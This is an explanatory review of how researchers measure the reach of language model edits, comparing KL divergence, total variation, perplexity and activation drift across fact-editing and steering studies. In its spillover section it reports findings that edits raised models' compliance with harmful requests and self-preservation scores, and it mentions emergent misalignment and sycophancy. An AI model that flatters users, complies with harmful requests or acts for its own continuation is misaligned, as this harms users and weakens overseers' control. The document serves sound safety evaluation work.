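# Divergence on neutral inputs as a measure of how far a language model edit reaches

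## What an edit changes and how the change is measured

Given the beginning of a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the model's next-token distribution. A chatbot writes by drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again.

An edit is any deliberate change to the behaviour of a trained model, such as making a chatbot flatter its users less or give a different answer to some moral question. An edit can also change other behaviour, which the person who made it may not think to check. One way to estimate how far an edit reaches is to run the original and edited models on text unrelated to the edit and measure how much they differ. This method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what went wrong, but it is unclear whether the resulting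 number tracks the changes that matter for safety.

A toy example is enough to define all the measures. In this example, only three tokens can follow "The museum reopened in the", and the original model gives "spring" a probability of 0.7, "summer" 0.2 and "autumn" 0.1. After an edit to make the model less sycophantic, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the edit has changed a prediction that has nothing to do with sycophancy.

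### Three kinds of edit

Weight rewriting computes new values for some of the model's weights, which are its internal parameters, and writes them in directly. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one layer by adding a matrix built from two vectors. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. People mostly use both to edit facts. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ROME edit that changes the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. The same procedure works on values. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used ROME to replace a model's answers to moral scenarios, such as whether a student should exaggerate their own share of a group project. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgements about actions.

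Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models to adopt eleven personas, including a sycophant that always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes. They trained each student model to prefer a teacher model's answers, written in the persona, over its own ordinary answers. The student then trained on 12,000 transcripts it had generated by describing its own character and talking to a copy of itself.

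Steering leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, it computes a vector at each layer for each token (its activations), and steering adds a fixed vector to these:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is a unit vector in the direction of some trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added a "Skeptic" vector at one middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B. This vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a skeptic and when it answers as its default assistant. With the vector added, the model picked the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 9.6 percentage points less often. Removing the vector restores the original model, whereas undoing the other two kinds of edit requires a saved copy.

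### Dispositions and spillover

A disposition is a lasting tendency in how a model behaves, such as sycophancy, caution or a value it favours. Spillover is any change in dispositions or abilities that the editor did not intend.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, turned this into a number. They chose 24 traits, pushed a model toward one of them at a time, and had an AI judge score the model's answers on all 24, from 0 to 100, with at least 100 test questions per trait. Spillover from trait A to trait B is then

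$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{model edited toward } A) - z_B(\text{original model})$$

where $z_B$ is the average judge score for B after two adjustments. A logit transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so that a move from 2 to 5 counts for more than a move from 50 to 53. Dividing by the standard deviation of these scores then puts all traits on one scale.

On average the unintended shifts were about a quarter as large as the intended one, and some went in directions few people would have expected. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, although one would expect a fall based on human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation score by 1.10. Both figures are averages over three models, and both effects were positive in all three. However, the team ran each combination only once, and notes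 that the example answers carry cues about many traits besides the intended one, so some of the unintended shifts may come from the data.

Hunter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on datasets meant to teach nothing in particular still changed the models' traits. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 0.34 lower on caring about the user and 0.15 higher on complying with harmful requests.

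Edits can also reduce a model's abilities, and the size of the loss seems to depend on the method. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports that existing ways of editing a model's personality by changing many neurons cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5% to 66%. After Huang and colleagues' moral edits, scores on four general benchmarks changed by little more than a point at most, but a single edit shifted the model's moral accuracy across scenarios it had not targeted. Huang and colleagues' result is more worrying for anyone who checks an edited model by rerunning the usual benchmarks, because those scores would barely show the change.

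### Why people want a measure without a list

One response is to test more traits. In one of the broadest such tests, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours on three open models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 affected behaviours for each one steered. The test required about 128,000 generated answers per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours. People ordinarily steer first and then check a few hand-picked metrics.

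Even a list of 67 behaviours contains only what someone chose to include. Maiya and colleagues track about 150 one-word traits and acknowledge that their list is not comprehensive. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, argue that fixed benchmarks score models along dimensions a curator chose beforehand, so they are poor at catching changes that nobody expected. A famous example of such a change is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning models on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, made them harmful much more broadly, which surprised researchers.

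Neutral inputs are texts with no intended connection to the edited trait, such as encyclopedia sentences or ordinary user requests. The footprint of an edit is how much it changes the model on such text, by a stated measure. In a typical case, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) edits models so that they stop reciting memorised text, then compares next-token distributions before and after the edit on random contexts. It separately checks how well the edited model predicts Wikipedia text. Measuring a footprint doesn't require correct answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues for evaluating fact edits this way, by comparing the edited model with the unedited one on a continuous scale.

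Divergence on neutral inputs depends on which text someone chooses, and a change that only shows up in conversations about medicine will not appear in sentences about museums. The divergence also measures how large a change is but not what the change means. A shift in token probabilities from 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 gets the same number whether the tokens are three seasons or "no", "maybe" and "yes" in reply to a request for help with a crime.

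### KL divergence and total variation

To compare two models fairly, researchers run both on one fixed text, a procedure called teacher forcing. If each model wrote its own text, the two would be working from different words after the first disagreement. Let $p_t$ be the original model's next-token distribution at position $t$ of a text with $T$ positions, and $q_t$ the edited model's. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the two standard measures in this form:

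$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v \big|q_t(v) - p_t(v)\big|$$

The inner sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. KL divergence takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities and averages it, weighting each token by how likely the original model made it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the museum example:

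$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 \text{ nats}$$

For scale, Felicio found a median divergence of 0.108 nats after rounding models' weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller.

Total variation, which is easier to picture, is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. Here, a probability of 0.1 moved from "spring" to "summer". With suitably matched random draws, the two models would produce the same token 90% of the time. Both still rank "spring" highest, so a program that always takes the top token would choose the same token with either model. How divergence translates into changed decisions is a separate question.

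Total variation and KL can give very different results for the same edit. Suppose a different edit had left "spring" at 0.7, raised "summer" to 0.299 and cut "autumn" to 0.001. Total variation would be 0.099, almost the same as before. KL would be 0.38, about fourteen times larger, because it rises sharply when the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that the original model gave a real chance. For a safety question, that sensitivity might be useful, or it might only add noise from a token that rarely comes up.

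KL also depends on which model comes first. In the museum example, swapping the two gives 0.029 instead of 0.027. By convention, the original model comes first. Felicio's reason is that the question is how the change disturbs the original model's decisions. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the same direction, as does *KLOD* (2026), a fact-editing method designed to keep the rest of the distribution unchanged.

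The papers differ on where in the text they measure KL. Felicio averages over all positions. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use only the token that follows each test prompt. *KLOD* reports separate figures for positions inside the prompt and inside the answer. A KL of 0.03 in two papers may therefore represent different amounts of change, even if both used the same text.

### Perplexity and its link to KL

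Perplexity is older and simpler, and it involves one model at a time. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Higher perplexity means that the model predicted the text less well. To measure the effect of an edit, one computes the perplexity of the original and edited models and compares them. For this purpose, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, built a fixed set of 10,000 English sentences from sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, with smaller subsets of 1,000 and 50 for quick checks.

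Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. If the museum sentence continues with "spring", the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. If it continues with "summer", the loss falls by 0.405, because the edited model gave that word more probability. If it continues with "autumn", the loss doesn't change. The effect of the edit on perplexity therefore depends on how often each word appears in the text, which varies with who wrote it.

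Suppose the original model wrote it. Then "spring" turns up 70% of the time and "summer" 20%, and the average change in loss is 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.2 × 0.405, or 0.027. This is exactly the KL divergence, and not by coincidence. An identity in *MAUVE* (2021), a work on measuring the gap between machine and human text, gives the perplexity of text from a source $P$ under a model $R$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\big(H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R)\big)$$

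$H(P)$ is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that no model can remove. Let $P$ be the original model. When $R$ is also the original model, the KL term is zero and the perplexity in the example is 2.230. When $R$ is the edited model, the KL term is 0.027 and the perplexity is 2.290. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the ratio of the perplexities is $e^{0.027}$, or about 1.027. On text sampled from the original model, the expected rise in log perplexity therefore equals the KL from the original to the edited model. KL is never negative, so the expected log perplexity on such text cannot fall.

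Text written by people is another matter, and that is what nearly everyone uses. If people's choices follow a distribution $r$, the expected change in log perplexity is $\mathrm{KL}(r\|q) - \mathrm{KL}(r\|p)$, the edited model's distance from people minus the original's. That can come out almost anywhere. The edit below is the same in every row, with a KL of 0.027 and a total variation of 0.1:

| How often people write "spring", "summer", "autumn" | Change in log perplexity | Perplexity multiplies by |
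|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.083 | 1.086 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (same as the original model) | +0.027 | 1.027 |
| 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | +0.016 | 1.016 |
| 0.652, 0.248, 0.100 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (same as the edited model) | −0.029 | 0.971 |

In the last row the edit counts as an improvement. In the row above it, perplexity registers no edit at all.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that after MEMIT edits, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original even though the output distribution had moved, as measured by KL. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Some tokens of the test text become more likely and others less likely, and the gains and losses cancel in the average. In their data, the compressed model's log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise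 added, and such noise leaves perplexity unchanged however strong it is. They call this a good analogy for compression but don't claim that it is an accurate model. They also distinguish capability metrics such as perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics such as KL, which measure how far it is from another model. Yang and colleagues propose perplexity for detecting drastic change in an edited model and disclaim any finer use.

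### Internal states

The last of these measures, representation drift, is the distance between the original and edited models' activations, rather than their outputs, on the same text. To compute it, one records each model's activation vector at a given layer for every token, then averages the length of the difference between the two vectors over the text.

This measure is limited for steering because, at the layer where the steering vector is added, it doesn't depend on the vector's direction. The vector has length one, so drift there equals the size of $\alpha$ at every token. Kelkar and colleagues compared their role vectors with ten random vectors at the same strength, so drift at that layer was the same for both. On Gemma, the random vectors barely changed sycophancy, while the skeptical roles had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen 3 32B, the other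 model they tested, random vectors also lowered sycophancy by a fair amount, and the gap shrank to between 1.0 and 1.7 standard deviations, so the size of the added vector may account for part of the effect there. Drift in later layers, after the model has processed the added vector, does depend on direction.

Researchers measure spillover in different ways. Some use the full next-token distribution, because everything a user sees is generated from it. Others use perplexity, which takes little compute and quickly reveals a badly damaged model. A third group examines activations, on the theory that a disposition can shift inside the model before the change shows in its text. Others think the only way to find out how a model behaves is to put it in situations and score what it does, even if that takes a long list of situations.

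## The case for measuring shifts in the model's predictions

An edit can change what a user reads only by changing the model's next-token distribution somewhere. If the original and edited models gave identical probabilities at every step of every possible reply to a prompt, they would produce each reply equally often. Any test of those replies would then give the same result on average, whether it looked for flattery, recklessness or a trait nobody has named yet. Testing a list of behaviours, however long, can't rule out changes in behaviours that aren't on it.

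Measuring the shift also requires no correct answers or labels, and the result varies continuously, so it can reflect small shifts that a pass-or-fail test would often miss. Total variation has the same advantages, but most people who edit models use KL divergence.

The guarantee covers only prompts that someone runs. Extending it to other prompts requires evidence, most of which comes from work on editing facts in language models.

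### How KL entered fact editing

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced MEND, a set of small networks that turn one correction, such as a new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", into a change to a model's weights. They called an editor local if this quantity was small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\mathrm{loc}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\big)$$

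Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\theta_e}$ are the original and edited models, and $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is a random input that is very probably unrelated to the edit, such as "What team does Messi play for?". MEND's training loss combined the same KL term with one that rewarded the new answer. Others had tried to protect a model by limiting how far its weights could move, but Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 observation by De Cao and colleagues that such limits don't always keep the model's outputs close to the original.

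In their results, however, Mitchell and colleagues reported "drawdown", the rise in perplexity or fall in accuracy after an edit. On question answering with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, accuracy drawdown was below 0.001 for all four editors they compared. One editor's edits succeeded 4% of the time and another's 89%, so it would be surprising if the two had disturbed the model equally little. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that T5 wasn't fully trained on the task, in which case the edits may have served as extra training.

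Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed in 2023 how much an answer-based score could miss. The usual benchmark, CounterFact, includes a Neighborhood Score. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, this score measures how often the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" when prompted about other things in Paris. But in GPT-2 edited with the ROME method, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The Neighborhood Score missed both problems because its prompts never mentioned the Louvre and it compared only two tokens.

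They fixed both. Their Neighborhood KL Divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary after each test prompt, and their new version of the benchmark puts the edited statement in front of the prompt. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to one layer:

| Editor | Neighborhood Score, plain prompts | Neighborhood Score, edit stated first | Growth in KL when the edit comes first |
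|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | – |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.6 times |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 11 times |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 5 times |

On plain prompts, MEMIT had the lowest KL of the three editors. With the edit stated first, FT-L did. A better metric therefore didn't remove the need to choose good prompts, and the choice of prompts decided which editor won. (The KL values themselves are a few millionths, far below those in later papers, perhaps because the code averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary where the formula sums. The ratios are safer to use.)

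### What answer-based scores actually measure

The most thorough argument for switching to KL divergence comes from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, by a team from the National University of Singapore and several other universities. The team first asked an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset commonly used to check that edits leave unrelated facts intact. A second model judged whether each reply agreed with the dataset's answer.

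Only about 33% of the model's replies agreed with the dataset. For the rest, the benchmark was testing whether an edit had preserved knowledge that the model never had. Even when the model knew the fact, its reply matched the dataset's wording exactly only 0.5% of the time, because "MIT" counts as wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

A more lenient score is the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. This score was 40.6% for facts the model had learned and 37.6% for facts it hadn't. After "Massachusetts", a model will predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question, so most of the score reflects how predictable the answer's wording is.

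The team's alternative is the KL between the original and edited models at the last token of the question, before any part of an answer could prompt the rest. Since a value in nats means little to most people, they add a second metric, top-k overlap:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

$S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the original model's $k$ most likely next tokens after question $q$, and $S_k(q,\theta^*)$ is the same set for the edited model. If four of the top five tokens remain in the top five after the edit, the overlap at $k=5$ is 80%. At $k=1$, the overlap is the share of questions on which the most likely token stays the same. Changing $k$ changes how strict the test is.

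Overlap is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the probabilities and the order of tokens within the top $k$. In the museum example, where the edit moved a probability of 0.1 from "spring" to "summer", the overlap is 100% at every $k$, even though KL is 0.027 nats.

### Two thousand edits under a varying penalty

To test the metrics, the team needed a series of edited models whose order of damage they already knew. MEMIT provides one, because it finds the weight change $\Delta$ by minimising

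$$\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

$W$ is the block of weights to edit. Each $k_i$ is the vector that enters that block when the model processes a fact to be changed, and $m_i$ is the output that would produce the new answer. The $k_j$ come from unrelated facts, so the second sum is small when the edit barely changes the block's output on them. The number $\lambda$, usually 15,000, sets how strictly the edit protects those facts.

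The team made 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeated this with $\lambda$ at five values spanning four orders of magnitude. On CounterFact, they computed a pairwise score, which works like the Neighborhood Score but compares whole answers. ZsRE has no pairs to compare, so they used the token score there. Scores and overlaps are percentages, and KL is in nats:

| Penalty λ | CounterFact pairwise score | CounterFact KL | CounterFact top-1 overlap | ZsRE token score | ZsRE KL | ZsRE top-1 overlap |
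|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, KL grew about 37-fold from the strictest penalty to the loosest, while the pairwise score fell by 2.6 points. Exact matches with the dataset's answer stayed between 22% and 24% throughout. With the loosest penalty, the model's most likely next token had changed on a quarter of the unrelated prompts, but the pairwise score was about two points lower than the unedited model's.

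The team then used Kendall's tau to compare each metric's ranking of the models with a ranking by the measured size of $\|\Delta k_j\|$, the change in the block's output on unrelated facts. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. KL and top-k overlap both had a tau of 1.00 on both datasets. For the answer-based scores, tau was 0.20 (exact match) and 0.87 (pairwise) on CounterFact, and 0.73 (exact match) and 0.60 (token score) on ZsRE.

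Those last two figures are worse than they look, because the team reports tau without its sign. On ZsRE, the token score rose from 38.5 to about 43 as the edits became less careful, and exact matches rose from 0.2% to about 5%. Both metrics ranked the models mostly backwards, and someone relying on them would conclude that 2,000 edits had improved the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. A likely reason is that the edits taught the model to answer in the dataset's terse style, much as Mitchell and colleagues suspected with T5.

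The pairwise score deserves more credit, because its 0.87 on CounterFact has the right sign and its problem is mainly that it moves so little. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell by 17 points over the sweep and ranked the edited models perfectly. KL's one poor result, a tau of 0.73 on ZsRE, was also on Qwen. KL rose to about 5 nats, then fell to 4.8 at the loosest penalty. By then the most likely token was unchanged on only about one question in twenty, so KL was failing to rank models that were already badly damaged.

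### Ranking ten editors

The same team compared ten published editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and this is where the choice of metric would change someone's decision. These are seven of them on ZsRE, with everything except KL in percent:

| Editor | Edit success | Token score | KL | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| RECT | 91.8 | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
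| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| WISE | 40.6 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |

AdaEdit and PMET had the two best token scores of all ten methods, but both changed the model's most likely next token on more than 86% of unrelated questions. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty with a restriction that limits the weight change to directions that should not affect unrelated facts. Its answer-based scores were level with MEMIT's or slightly ahead on ZsRE, but its KL was about 50% higher. The team attributes the higher KL to the restriction being only approximate.

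A low KL can also mean that the edit didn't work. On CounterFact, WISE had by far the smallest KL, at 0.09, but its edit success was 18%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. KL is therefore informative only alongside a measure of edit success.

The team's last argument is that if some methods disturb the model less than others, the methods should rank in a similar order on both datasets. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for top-1 overlap, compared with 0.28 and −0.09 for the answer-based scores. This supports KL less strongly than it seems to, because a metric can be consistently wrong. Also, three of the ten methods gave almost the same figures as MEMIT on this model, so there were fewer than ten independent comparisons. On GPT-2 XL, tau was 0.73 for KL but only 0.47 for top-1 overlap.

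Other researchers have begun to use these metrics. For instance, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports KL divergence and top-k overlap alongside the usual scores.

### KL as a fixed budget for steering

Comparing two steering vectors is harder than it sounds, because at the same strength one of them may simply disturb the model more. Comparisons between models are worse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that a strength which suited Llama and Qwen gave a side effect about 100 times larger in Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose activations are far longer vectors. So they held the side effect fixed instead, and defined it as

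$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$N$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token distributions after sentence $x$, without and with steering. For each model and concept, $K$ was fixed at a small budget between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, and the directions were compared by how much each achieved at that budget.

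They tried six strengths per direction and interpolated to reach the budget. They interpolated in $\sqrt{K}$ because $K$ grows roughly with the square of a small push, so $\sqrt{K}$ grows roughly in proportion to the push. In the museum example, moving a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1 from "spring" to "summer" likewise cuts KL to about a quarter, from 0.027 to 0.007.

The budget let them compare steering directions at equal $K$. People often steer with a probe, the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations. The best probe for truthfulness moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Because $K$ was equal, a weaker push from the probe can't explain the gap. The best steering direction also stayed away from the probe's end of the range when they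 read off their results at budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal $K$ need not mean equal disruption of behaviour on a particular task, and their results support this. In one experiment, they steered models toward admitting ignorance. On questions the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same $K$ raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. These effects are intended, and a budget is supposed to expose such differences. But they also show that two interventions with the same $K$ on Wikipedia sentences can have very different effects on other prompts, and $K$ would not distinguish them.

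One tested steering method switches on only when the activations already point close enough to the chosen direction. It switches on less often for neutral text than for task text, so $K$ understates its effect on task text. The same could happen with any edit whose effect depends on the topic.

### Separating the intended change from the rest

KL includes both the intended change and the damage at the position where a model gives an edited answer. To avoid this, *KLOD* removes the new answer's token, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes KL on those.

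Suppose an edit is meant to make "summer" the answer in the museum example, and raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.9. One version of the edit leaves "spring" seven times as likely as "autumn", as before. Another makes them equally likely. The full KL is large for both versions and differs only modestly between them, at 1.36 nats for the first and 1.62 for the second. The non-target KL is 0 for the first and 0.32 for the second, because only the second changed the relative probabilities of "spring" and "autumn", which the edit should have left alone.

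Separating non-target KL from full KL made a large difference in practice. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, KLOD and a rival method, UltraEdit, had almost the same full KL at the edited answers, 4.94 and 4.96 nats, but KLOD's non-target KL was 0.147 and UltraEdit's was 4.65. KLOD's edits succeeded 99.7% of the time and UltraEdit's 36%, so KLOD's full KL came mostly from the intended edits, while UltraEdit's came mostly from collateral change.

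KLOD also penalises these divergences during training. In a version without the penalty on other positions, replacing the non-target KL at answer positions with the full KL lowered its locality score from 41.3 to 32.9. This score reflects how well the edit preserves the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

Most edits to dispositions have no single target token, so this exact split isn't available. For example, no one word should become more likely when a model is made less sycophantic. Measuring on neutral text avoids the problem because no change is intended there.

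### The gap between predictions and behaviour

The main objection to the Singapore-led team's evidence is that they checked KL only against the strength of a penalty, and not against anything a user would notice. The penalty limits how much the edited weights change their output on unrelated facts. A perfect correlation with it shows that a bigger disturbance inside the model produces a bigger shift in its predictions. A good measure should have this property, and the answer-based scores lacked it, but it doesn't show that the shift matters. The team concede that penalty strength does not uniquely determine how well an edit preserves other knowledge, but argue that the two should be reasonably correlated because the penalty is meant to limit drift. They also acknowledge that reading one token per question misses longer-range effects, which they consider acceptable for the sake of a simple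 test.

*KLOD* offers a partial answer, because it reports both KL and the locality score. LocFT-BF, a strong fine-tuning method, had a KL of 10.1 nats at the answers to unrelated prompts and a locality score of 1.9 out of 100, while KLOD had a KL of 1.1 nats and a score of 44.8. The method with the larger divergence therefore had the lower locality score. But the score still counts predicted tokens, and the paper cautions that such metrics may not capture broader behaviour.

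Facts are also a favourable case for KL, because the answer to a factual question usually starts at the next token, which is where these studies measure it. None of the fact-editing studies scored a disposition such as flattery, which may not appear until the third sentence of a reply, and only if the user has shown the model something to flatter.

Tests on neutral text can miss damage that is easy to find elsewhere. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* edits models against memorised text by suppressing particular tokens. After single edits to OLMo-7B, an open model, the next-token distributions on random contexts barely moved, and scores on three benchmark tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. But in other contexts that needed the suppressed tokens, the edits damaged 19% of the predictions that the original model had got right, compared with 4% for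 a rival method. The damage rose to 53% when each edit was allowed 20 weight updates instead of five.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured KL divergence on such contexts by putting the edit in front of their prompts. This works only for someone who already suspects where the damage will be, whereas neutral text was appealing because nobody had to guess.

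## The case for perplexity as a cheap alarm

Some edits do so much damage that even a crude measure can detect it. After Yang and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J one new fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text, and its scores on three standard tasks fell close to random guessing. The researchers called this collapse and wanted to detect it without running a set of benchmarks after every edit.

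Perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary sentences is about the least demanding check available. It requires no questions or answers, and the original model has to be run only once to get a single number for comparison, whereas KL divergence requires its whole next-token distribution at every position. Even so, computing perplexity for every combination of four editing methods, three models and two sets of edits took about 43 days on one GPU, with only 50 sentences per edit. Running several benchmarks each time would have taken far too long.

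Collapse from a single edit was rare. Of the 21,919 edits in a dataset, each applied separately with ROME, 77 raised perplexity above 1,000 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed the problem by testing samples of edits or reporting averages. At GPT-J's rate, a random sample of 100 edits would contain no collapse about two times in three.

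### How well perplexity tracked the damage

To test perplexity as a stand-in for benchmarks, Yang and colleagues produced edited versions of each model at 23 levels of perplexity. Twenty were between the original value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The editing method didn't matter, so they used whichever one reached the right level. One ROME edit raised Llama 2's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 rounds of fine-tuning raised it only to 97.

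They then scored the models on tasks such as PIQA (practical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and, for Llama 2 only, Natural Questions (factual questions). Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant. The correlation was weaker on two tasks where scores had already fallen as low as they could while perplexity was still rising.

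The usual locality score was much worse than perplexity at detecting damage. GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score after an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, even though its perplexity rose from 68.4 to 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy fell from 71% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. An edit that changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto got a locality score of zero but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy unchanged.

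Still, a rank correlation over a range that runs up to 50,000 is not hard to get. Most people would notice a model at the upper end within a sentence or two. Yang and colleagues' own results show why they reserve perplexity for spotting drastic change. They applied 107 ordinary fact edits in a row to Llama 2 7B with each of four methods (task scores in percent):

| Method | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
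|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The alarm is meant to detect cases like the last two rows. The MEMIT row fits less well, because that model had lost nearly all its ability to answer Natural Questions at a tenth of the perplexity that Yang and colleagues count as collapse.

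A cutoff relative to the original model would work better, since MEMIT had raised perplexity by a factor of 2.7. It would also be easier to compare across studies. The unedited GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 68 on Yang and colleagues' sentences but 17.8 on the Wikipedia text in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, so a fixed threshold of 1,000 allows a larger relative increase on the Wikipedia text.

### A replication, and the cause of the collapse

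Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with three edits that earlier work hadn't used. They describe a tool for inspecting edited models, and the edits serve as a demonstration of it. Earlier research had found that ROME tends to wreck a model when the subject of the edit is a single token at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues therefore chose one edit that fits this description and two that don't:

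- "China is located on the continent of" → "Antarctica" raised perplexity about 50 times.
- "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" → "Australia" left it nearly identical, as the subject has more than one token.
- "The capital of Germany is" → "Paris" also left it normal, as the subject comes in the middle.

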